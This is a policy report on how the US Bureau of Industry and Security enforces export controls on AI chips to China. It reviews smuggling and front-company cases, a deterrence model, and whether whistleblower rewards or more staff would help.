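# Enforcing AI chip export controls: whistleblower rewards and staffing at the Bureau of Industry and Security

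## Chip export controls and how they are enforced

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, or the Bureau), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. It writes the rules, decides on license applications and investigates violations. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Since October 2022 the Bureau has used them to restrict China's access to the chips that train and run advanced AI systems.

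The chips are small, sell for tens of thousands of dollars apiece, and are in high demand in China, so people evade the rules. This report examines two proposed remedies: paying whistleblowers a share of the fines their information brings in, as a Senate bill would do, and giving the Bureau more staff. Judging either requires knowing what the rules forbid, who enforces them, and how a suspicion leads to a fine.

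### Which chips need a license

The rules classify chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200, from the Blackwell family, has a TPP of about 36,000.

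A chip above the threshold needs a license to be sent to China (including Hong Kong), Macau, or other countries under a US arms embargo. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed license applications under a "presumption of denial" and in practice refused them. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of mid-range chips for customers in China and Macau. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Blackwell chips exceed these limits and still face the presumption of denial.

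The easier review comes with conditions. An exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States, and they may not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The policy also covers only exports from the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips go first to the United States, where the importer pays a 25 percent tariff, and then to China or Macau.

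The US government approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, against requests for 3.4 million, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But Beijing has held up large-scale imports, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why.

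License requirements depend on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located. Since November 2023, overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China have also needed a license. The Bureau confirmed this on May 31, 2026 in guidance that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarizes. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had moved the requirement into the new and much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. Exporters' compliance teams began to ask whether the older requirement still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes administration officials arguing over the same question, and over whether companies had used the gap to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in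 Malaysia and Singapore. Such confusion helps defendants, because a criminal conviction requires proof that the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but excludes customers whose parent company is American, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Before this, an exporter with no reason for suspicion could lawfully send Blackwell servers to a local company in Malaysia without applying for a license, and the US government would start a record of the sale only if something went wrong afterwards. The exporter should now have to file an application, which officials can check.

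The same rule addresses a way around the controls that involves no shipment to China at all, which is renting the chips over the internet. Exporters now need a license, anywhere in the world, if they know that the chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That is around 760 H200s, or 330 B200s. Somebody will have to police this as well, and it was not obviously the Bureau's own idea: the agency announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

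### Chips made abroad, and the two kinds of evasion

The *foreign direct product rule* lets an American agency forbid a Taiwanese factory to sell chips to a Chinese customer. Under this rule, a chip made abroad falls under US export law if it meets the performance criteria and its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. All the leading foundries (companies that manufacture chips designed by others) depend on American tools, so practically all advanced AI chips meet the technology condition. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps this provision's worldwide reach. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote new rules of the same type to limit certain countries' ability to make advanced chips themselves.

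People can violate these controls in two main ways. The first, *smuggling*, is moving finished controlled chips, or servers containing them, to a barred destination or user without the required license. For example, a trader in Texas might buy fifty Blackwell servers, tell the distributor they are for a data center in Houston, and ship them to Shenzhen in crates marked as office equipment.

In *proxy fabrication*, a front company poses as a foundry's customer to get chips made for a barred firm. Suppose a Chinese chip designer is on the Entity List, the Bureau's list of foreign parties that may not receive specified US-controlled goods without a license. The designer pays a new company in Singapore to submit its design to a foundry in Taiwan. The foundry makes 100,000 chips, believing they are for a Singaporean startup, and the startup sends them to the designer. No American product has changed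 hands, and the foundry's engineers are best placed to notice the scheme because they have seen the design.

The Bureau has tried to put some of the burden of enforcement on the foundries. Since January 2025, they have had to presume that a chip made with advanced processes is a controlled AI chip, unless the Bureau trusts the designer or specific evidence shows that the chip falls below the limits. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways foundries can overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

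### Who enforces what

Three groups do most of the Bureau's enforcement work. Special agents investigate cases in the United States and can make arrests and conduct searches. Analysts review license applications, shipping records and intelligence to find suspicious transactions and pick targets for inspection. Export control officers, posted at American embassies and consulates, carry out *end-use checks*, in which they visit the declared user to see whether the goods are there. They need the host government's cooperation, and in China the Ministry of Commerce has to arrange the visit.

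Licensing also affects enforcement, because inspectors later check for compliance with the conditions written into a license. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review license applications alongside the Bureau. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the Bureau did not give these agencies ready access to all the relevant information. Officials at those agencies also told the auditors that the Bureau had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. The Bureau replied that the conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms.

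Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Its prosecutors work with the Bureau's agents and with two much larger agencies, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. The FBI's counterintelligence agents get involved when a foreign government may be behind the purchases. Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, pursues smuggling into and out of the country, and Customs and Border Protection, part of the same department, can stop shipments at the port. This overlap complicates any argument based on the Bureau's size, because some of the people investigating chip smuggling work for other agencies. But for the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, export violations are one of many responsibilities, along with drugs, espionage and terrorism.

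These American agents need the local police to search a warehouse in Johor or arrest a broker in Singapore, and the local police enforce local law. Breaking an American export rule is often not a crime in the country where it happens, so the police there need a charge under their own law, such as fraud for lying to the supplier about the end user. Otherwise the United States has to seek extradition or wait for the suspect to travel.

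### From lead to penalty

A case starts with a *lead*, which is any information that could prompt an investigation. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists end-use checks, cargo detentions and whistleblower reports among the usual sources. Companies also report their own violations in the hope of lighter treatment. A lead from a person outside the agency is a *tip*, and rewards are meant to encourage tips.

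Bureau staff then triage the lead by determining whether the chip needed a license for that destination, whether anyone had one, and whether there is a person or company within reach of US law. A vague lead may fail on any of these grounds, and even a good lead can fail if nobody has time to read it properly.

If agents take up the case, they can send administrative subpoenas, order a company to preserve its documents, ask to interview its staff and sometimes copy its devices. Much of the work is checking for inconsistencies. A payment may come from a company that appears nowhere on the shipping papers, or the declared data center may lack the power and cooling to run the servers it supposedly bought. Either is a warning sign, but investigators still have to show where the chips went, and the records that would prove it are often abroad.

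At this point the case can become civil, criminal, or both at once. In a civil case, the Bureau generally doesn't have to prove intent. Its lawyers send the company proposed charges, and most companies settle. If a company doesn't settle, an administrative law judge hears the case. For weak or minor cases, the Bureau can send a warning letter instead. For criminal prosecution, it refers the matter to the Justice Department, which has to prove a willful violation beyond a reasonable doubt.

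ECRA sets these maximum penalties:

- **Civil:** $300,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments had raised to $374,474 by 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Bureau can also revoke licenses and bar the violator from exporting.
- **Criminal:** a fine of $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Courts can also order forfeiture of the goods and proceeds.

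For a large chip deal, the civil fine is the bigger financial risk to a company. On a $10 million shipment, it can reach $20 million, twenty times the basic criminal fine. Actual penalties vary widely. In January 2026, a European company settled with the Bureau for $1.5 million after its Chinese subsidiary passed chipmaking items to a foundry on the Entity List. Six months earlier, a leading American supplier of chip-design software resolved civil and criminal cases over sales to another Chinese buyer on the list, for what Morrison Foerster reported as a $95 million administrative penalty plus $45 million in forfeitures.

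### The deterrence calculation

Punishing past violations matters less than *deterrence*, the violations that do not happen because people expect to be caught. The usual way to think about it goes back to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. Let G be the gain from a violation, p the chance of detection and punishment, and F the penalty. The violation pays if

G > p × F.

A broker who could make a $1 million profit by smuggling $10 million worth of servers would face a maximum civil penalty of $20 million. If the chance of being punished is 2 percent, the expected penalty is $400,000, which is less than the profit. The chance would have to exceed 5 percent for the expected penalty to outweigh the profit.

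A case has to get through every step above, so p is a product with one factor for each step, and it is low if any one factor is low. The figures in this table are invented, but they show why the two remedies are hard to judge separately.

| | Today | Rewards, same staff | Rewards and more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead reaches the Bureau | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Agents take it up | 50% | 25% | 50% |
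| They find enough proof | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| The case ends in a penalty | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Overall chance (p)** | **2%** | **2%** | **6%** |
| **Expected penalty on $20 million** | **$0.4 million** | **$0.4 million** | **$1.2 million** |

Rewards affect the first row. Staff affect every row, including the first, because analysts and export control officers also find leads themselves. In the middle column, rewards double the leads, but the same agents can still open only as many cases as before, so the broker's odds do not change. This is the pessimistic case. Rewards alone would raise p if agents had time to spare, or if tips were so much better than other leads that they displaced the ones that go nowhere. The example also leaves out the possibility that an insider who brings documents might improve the third row.

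The penalty, F, needs to be estimated as carefully as the probability, p, because few violators pay the maximum. If our broker expects to settle for $2 million, the chance of punishment has to reach 50 percent before the deal stops being worthwhile. The threat of prison raises F for anyone living in the United States, but it matters much less to an organizer who stays in Shenzhen and works through a shell company with an empty bank account. For that person, F may be close to zero whatever the statute allows, though customs officers could still seize the chips in transit. A distributor or a foundry has assets, a reputation and a business that depends on American goodwill, so it has far more reason to care about a small rise in p.

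## How controlled chips reach China, and how the known cases came to light

AI chip smugglers mostly get chips by lying about the customer. Someone who can lawfully buy the chips orders them from a distributor or server maker, names a user in a country where they can be sent without a license, and forwards them to China. Much of what the public knows about these schemes comes from American prosecutors, whose charges are only allegations unless the defendant has pleaded guilty or been convicted.

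### Operation Gatekeeper

The government's Operation Gatekeeper investigated a ring that bought chips inside the United States. According to The Wire China's reconstruction from court papers, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu used his shell company, Hao Global, to order more than 7,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. Two Chinese companies paid him through intermediaries across Asia. The court papers contain no sign that Lenovo took part, and Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork.

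The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 baseboards and cost $10.8 million. Each baseboard holds up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. For his next customer, a Hong Kong logistics company, Hsu ordered another 300 boards for $55.6 million and told Lenovo they were for an AI company in Thailand. Agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security detained that shipment in Atlanta in February 2025.

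The ring continued by a different route, sending chips to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there, directed by Fanyue Gong, covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers described the chips as adapters. In early May, agents "received information" about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover agent two days later and quietly removed the chips soon afterwards.

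The smugglers thought someone had stolen the chips, and a person connected to the Hong Kong company offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom on condition that a team could inspect the goods first. Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, organized the team. Federal investigators watched on camera as the inspectors checked the boxes. An associate then wired the money to a government-controlled account, and when the smugglers arrived with three trucks, agents detained the chips.

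Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, and Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty.

The Wire China wrote that it was unclear who told the agents about the warehouse. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that favors whistleblower rewards, told the publication that someone had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". The information led agents to the ring's warehouse and its people, which the detention of one shipment in Atlanta apparently could not do. It was useful because the Bureau had someone free to go undercover within two days.

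### American resellers, and a sale that fell through

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The charges concern more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers, filed papers naming permissible users, and routed the machines through Malaysia and Singapore to China. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore didn't require a license at the time, so the papers could look valid when a shipment left the United States.

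Two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million in the first ten months of 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies don't usually spend that much on servers, and a bank or a bookkeeper might well have wondered about the payments. Officials have not said what exposed the scheme. The FBI thanked unnamed private-sector "partners", who could be anyone from a supplier that sent a tip to a company that answered a subpoena. Lui faces charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money, but has not been convicted.

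Smaller cases follow the same pattern. In Tampa, Florida, prosecutors charged four people over Nvidia chips (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). On paper, the buyer was Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). The group allegedly exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s (Dennis, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, 2026). In Los Angeles, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang face charges over chips worth tens of millions of dollars (Justice Department, *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*).

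A case in Georgia is more informative because the chips never left the seller. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who claimed to represent a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a California hardware maker for about $170 million. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and later paid more than $20 million toward the order. Then, while the seller was arranging a compliance review, he asked it to copy two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, on the emails. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included.

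The chipmaker then could not verify the user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English tried again with a different Thai company and an order for 500 servers, which also failed. All three men were charged in March 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*. Prosecutors have text messages in which Kelly drafted an appeal for new partners that mentioned customers in China, and Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

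Ordinary compliance work can stop a very large order, at least when the smugglers are this careless. But refusing a sale doesn't by itself lead to a prosecution, and if the seller drops a suspicious customer without reporting it, that customer can try another seller. More than two years passed between the chipmaker's failed check and the arrests, and officials have not said whether either company alerted the government, or when.

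### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest American case involves Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

Prosecutors allege that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order servers in its own name. Supermicro shipped them to Taiwan and then on to that company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. That figure covers all of the company's purchases, though news reports often give it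 as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China, and that amount covers only late April to mid-May 2025.

The defendants allegedly planned to get through inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of replica servers that did not work. Supermicro's compliance team visited in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. The evening before a Commerce Department inspection in December, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

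An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels will miss this kind of fraud. Asking to see the servers running might expose it, but that takes longer and requires someone who knows the hardware. The fraud also required people to make the replicas, truck them to the warehouse and repack the real machines. Any of them could have known enough to alert the authorities. Prosecutors have not said whether one of them did, or whether the December inspection was routine or followed a lead.

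Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. Chang lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. Supermicro says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

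On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that extended the case to Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore. It adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive who was working on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Shao allegedly ordered servers through companies he owned to hide that the real customers were Megaspeed and buyers in China. The Justice Department says one of his companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The defendants in this version are Shao, Liaw and Chang, and no jury has heard the new allegations.

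The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed. Officials have not said what prompted the investigation.

### The Singapore servers

In early 2025, police in Singapore arrested three men over about $390 million worth of servers. The case began with an anonymous tip, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, which argues for the Senate's whistleblower bill. IAPS takes the case as evidence that insiders will come forward. That is plausible, but the tipster might also have been a competitor or an unpaid supplier. The tipster had no prospect of an American reward, so the case shows that some people report for other reasons, but not how many more would report for money.

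Singapore's prosecutors charged the men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to the suppliers about where the servers would end up, although IAPS describes the arrests as being for smuggling. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and when the government announced the case it did not yet know whether they had gone any further. The fraud charge does not require proof that any chips reached China, because it rests on what the men told the suppliers.

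Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026. They allege that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chips, out of a batch of 130, entered China, according to EconoTimes.

### Huawei, TSMC and the rules for foundries

All of these schemes involved finished Nvidia products. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, instead got chips of its own design from TSMC, the foundry that also makes Nvidia's. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 a special version of the foreign direct product rule has barred foundries that use American tools from making chips for it without a license. Huawei therefore had to get the chips through a customer that TSMC was willing to serve.

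That customer appears to have been Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC made Sophgo's *dies*, the pieces of patterned silicon that go inside finished chips. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart and sells its findings, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a TSMC die inside. Such a *teardown* can identify the maker because each foundry's process leaves characteristic structures in the silicon that are visible under a microscope. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The Bureau added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

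Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, according to IAPS, enough to make over a million of its newer Ascend 910C processors. Each 910C uses two dies, so they could make at most about 1.45 million processors, and fewer once dies that fail during assembly are excluded. Chinese factories could not have made nearly that many dies at the time. On paper, a 910C has roughly three-quarters of the processing performance of an H100. Even allowing for that, this one arrangement supplied more than a hundred times as much computing power as Hsu's ring tried to buy in eight months.

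The discovery came far too late to stop the shipments, and it came from a firm outside the supply chain that happened to be interested in how Huawei's chip was built. Employees at Sophgo, and perhaps at TSMC, could have raised concerns while the orders were still going through, because a customer known for bitcoin-mining chips was asking for millions of large AI processors.

TSMC may face a fine of $1 billion, according to IAPS. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, so a fine of that size would imply at least $500 million worth of dies. The Bureau can bring a civil case without proving intent, so being deceived is not a complete defense.

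The Bureau responded to the case with new duties for foundries. In November 2024 it told TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it introduced the general presumption that chips made with advanced processes are controlled AI chips. The presumption covers logic chips (those that do calculations, as opposed to storing data) from a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one. In the January version, a foundry could overcome it in one of three ways:

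- The Bureau has approved or authorized the designer. Authorized designers have to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which it passes on to the Bureau.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that the Bureau has approved confirms the same thing.

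The rule relies on transistor counts because a foundry or packager can estimate them from the silicon. For performance figures, it would have to trust the designer, who apparently lied in the Huawei case. If the rule had existed earlier, Sophgo would have had trouble with all three options because it was a Chinese company and, assuming its dies went to China unpackaged, no trusted packager would have seen the finished chip.

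The weak point is now the designer's identity. A front company could set up in a friendly country, hire some engineers, and apply to be an authorized designer. To catch it, someone has to check who owns and funds it, then check again a year later. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by taking into account where a designer's parent company is based, but a nominee owner can hide the parent.

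### How much gets through

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nobody counts smuggled chips on arrival, so they relied on indirect evidence, such as news reports about individual deals. Such a wide range seems about right given how little evidence there is.

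IAPS later wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of advanced chips, worth billions of dollars in total, had probably been smuggled over two years. Grunewald works at IAPS, so this is not really a second opinion. The *Financial Times* examined sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people in the trade, and concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened the controls. That figure is a minimum because reporters can count only the deals they find.

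Trade statistics are another possible source of leads. Two senators noted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Malaysia's imports of AI chips rose by more than 3,000 percent in one year. But companies were also building large data centers in Malaysia, and import figures don't show which servers stayed there.

The court cases provide a rough check on the estimates. Dennis added up four American cases and got about $974 million, though the total mixes completed exports with attempted ones, and for the Tampa case it counts payments instead of chips. The Supermicro case accounts for $510 million, over half the total. In one of Lui's alleged orders, a server cost about $280,000. At that price, with eight chips per server, the full $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers would contain around 70,000 chips, or fewer if many were the more expensive B200s. If all of those servers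 went to China, a single customer would account for up to half of Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for 2024, although its purchases were spread over two years.

If so, a few very large buyers may account for much of the trade, and catching one of them would matter more than catching dozens of people like the Tampa defendants. The estimates would also be fragile, because one undiscovered case the size of Supermicro's could change the total by tens of thousands of chips. Dividing the prosecuted cases by the estimated total doesn't give the share of smuggling that investigators catch, because the cases cover different years and the estimates are partly based on the same reports.

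### What Nvidia has said

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued partly from the size of the hardware, saying that a Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's largest at the time, weighs nearly two tons and is too heavy for a person to carry away. He added that customers knew diversion was forbidden and monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying.

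It was strange for Huang to say this in May 2025. Singapore had announced its arrests weeks earlier, and the Bureau's agents were in the middle of their undercover operation in New Jersey, though he may not have known about that. Prosecutors say that Supermicro servers were also leaving for China that month at a rate of more than $100 million a week. The weight of the systems was irrelevant, because smugglers were using freight companies and much of what they moved was smaller than a Grace Blackwell rack. Self-monitoring did not work well either, since Supermicro's auditors were apparently satisfied after counting dummy servers.

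Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, addressed Huang's remarks in their March 2026 letter. They asked the Commerce Department to determine whether Nvidia's statements had been materially false and had influenced licensing decisions, according to the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia had meanwhile moved to a narrower argument that did not rule out smuggling. It told The Wire China that it sold mainly to well-known partners, and that building data centers out of smuggled products was a "nonstarter" because Nvidia would not support or repair them.

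On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Nvidia had announced a new compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, three days before the hearing.

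The change matters for enforcement because Nvidia could provide leads. It has records of which partners bought which systems and which customers asked for repairs or software support. A company that sees no evidence of diversion has little reason to search those records for it.

### Who noticed

The table lists the cases by the source of the first lead, as far as anyone has disclosed it. The sums are not directly comparable.

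| Source of the first lead | Case | Sum | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tip | Singapore servers | $390 million | Three charged with fraud |
| Agency work, then information from an undisclosed source | Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Outside analyst | Huawei and TSMC | 2.9 million dies | Sophgo on the Entity List; possible fine for TSMC |
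| Company checks stopped the sale; source of the government's lead undisclosed | Georgia case | $170 million order, never completed | Three charged |
| Undisclosed | Supermicro and Megaspeed | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao charged |
| Undisclosed | Earthmade | More than $300 million | Lui charged |
| Undisclosed | Tampa | $3.9 million in payments | Four charged |
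| Undisclosed | Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars | Two charged |
| Undisclosed | Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 allegedly diverted | Nine charged |

No case on the list is known to have started with a press report. Tips account for one of the nine cases and probably part of another, but these counts don't give a reliable rate because the origins of some cases are undisclosed. Some of those may have started with tips, since prosecutors have good reasons to hide an informant's role. Others may have started with intercepted messages or other intelligence, which prosecutors have equally good reasons to hide.

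The list also makes American law enforcement look more effective than it is, because it favors cases where prosecutors could arrest someone. Prosecutors usually want a defendant within reach, and Hsu, Lui, Liaw and the Tampa group all lived in the United States. A ring that bought its servers from a distributor in Malaysia and never sent anyone to America would be much less likely to appear, no matter how the Bureau heard about it. The list leaves out smugglers nobody has noticed, so we cannot tell from it whether tips find more smugglers than inspections do.

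The known cases show that people outside the government had useful information, and that some of it reached investigators without any reward on offer. Several schemes involved more people than their organizers could easily keep quiet. Gong allegedly gave his relabeling instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members.

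## How many people the Bureau has, and what it has asked for

Tips from warehouse workers and suppliers go to a small agency. At the end of September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security had 585 funded posts, 52 of them vacant, so about 533 people worked there. Around 150 were criminal investigators. They enforce the rules on everything the Bureau controls, from aircraft parts to some firearms, so AI chips get only part of their time.

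### Growth from 2013 to 2024

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Bureau's annual funding roughly doubled from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2024, rising by $97 million to $191 million. After inflation, the increase was 52 percent. Funded posts rose from 403 to 585 over the same period. Each federal fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

More than half of the new posts went to work unrelated to export controls. In 2023 the Bureau gave 104 of them to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. The two offices that run export controls together gained only 77 posts in eleven years. Export Administration, which writes the rules and decides on license applications, went from 217 posts to 218. Export Enforcement, which employs the agents, analysts and export control officers, went from 171 to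 247.

In licensing, the work grew faster than the number of posts. The Bureau processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, and applications per post in Export Administration rose from about 114 a year to about 174. In enforcement, end-use checks rose by 46 percent, roughly in line with the number of posts. By these counts, licensing staff were under more strain than enforcement staff. But a visit to a gun shop counts the same as a visit to a data center with 2,000 servers, and GAO noted that the Bureau's figures leave out how long each task takes.

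In fiscal 2022 and 2023, Congress provided about $58 million of the eleven-year increase, including $22 million in an emergency law after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Bureau used some of the emergency money to create 57 temporary posts. It later moved 56 of them into vacant permanent posts, so part of the apparent expansion ended up filling old vacancies.

### The 2026 request and what Congress granted

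Congress kept the Bureau's budget at $191 million for fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested $303 million and 830 posts. *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, published by the Bureau, described this as the largest increase in the Bureau's history. Of the 245 extra posts, 193 were for special agents and 18 for export control officers.

The House Appropriations Committee released a bill with the full $303 million the Bureau had requested, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Three days later the Senate's committee approved $211 million, according to the newsletter's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final figure was $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. That was a 23 percent increase, compared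 with the 59 percent the Bureau had requested.

With that money, the enforcement office has 299 posts in fiscal 2026, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the July testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau. The office therefore gained 52 of the 226 new posts it had requested.

### The 2027 request

The administration made a larger request for fiscal 2027, asking for $450 million and 1,077 posts. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, said the extra $215 million would help hire "hundreds" of special agents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

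Summaries of the request disagree about what the 1,077 posts are. Easterling (2026), in *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*, describes them as an "addition" to the present staff. But the new posts listed in the request, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) summarize it, come to far fewer:

- 290 export enforcement agents
- 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases
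- 40 export control officers
- 38 engineers to decide whether goods needed a license and to testify in criminal cases
- 40 people for investigations under Section 232, the law that lets the president impose tariffs on national security grounds

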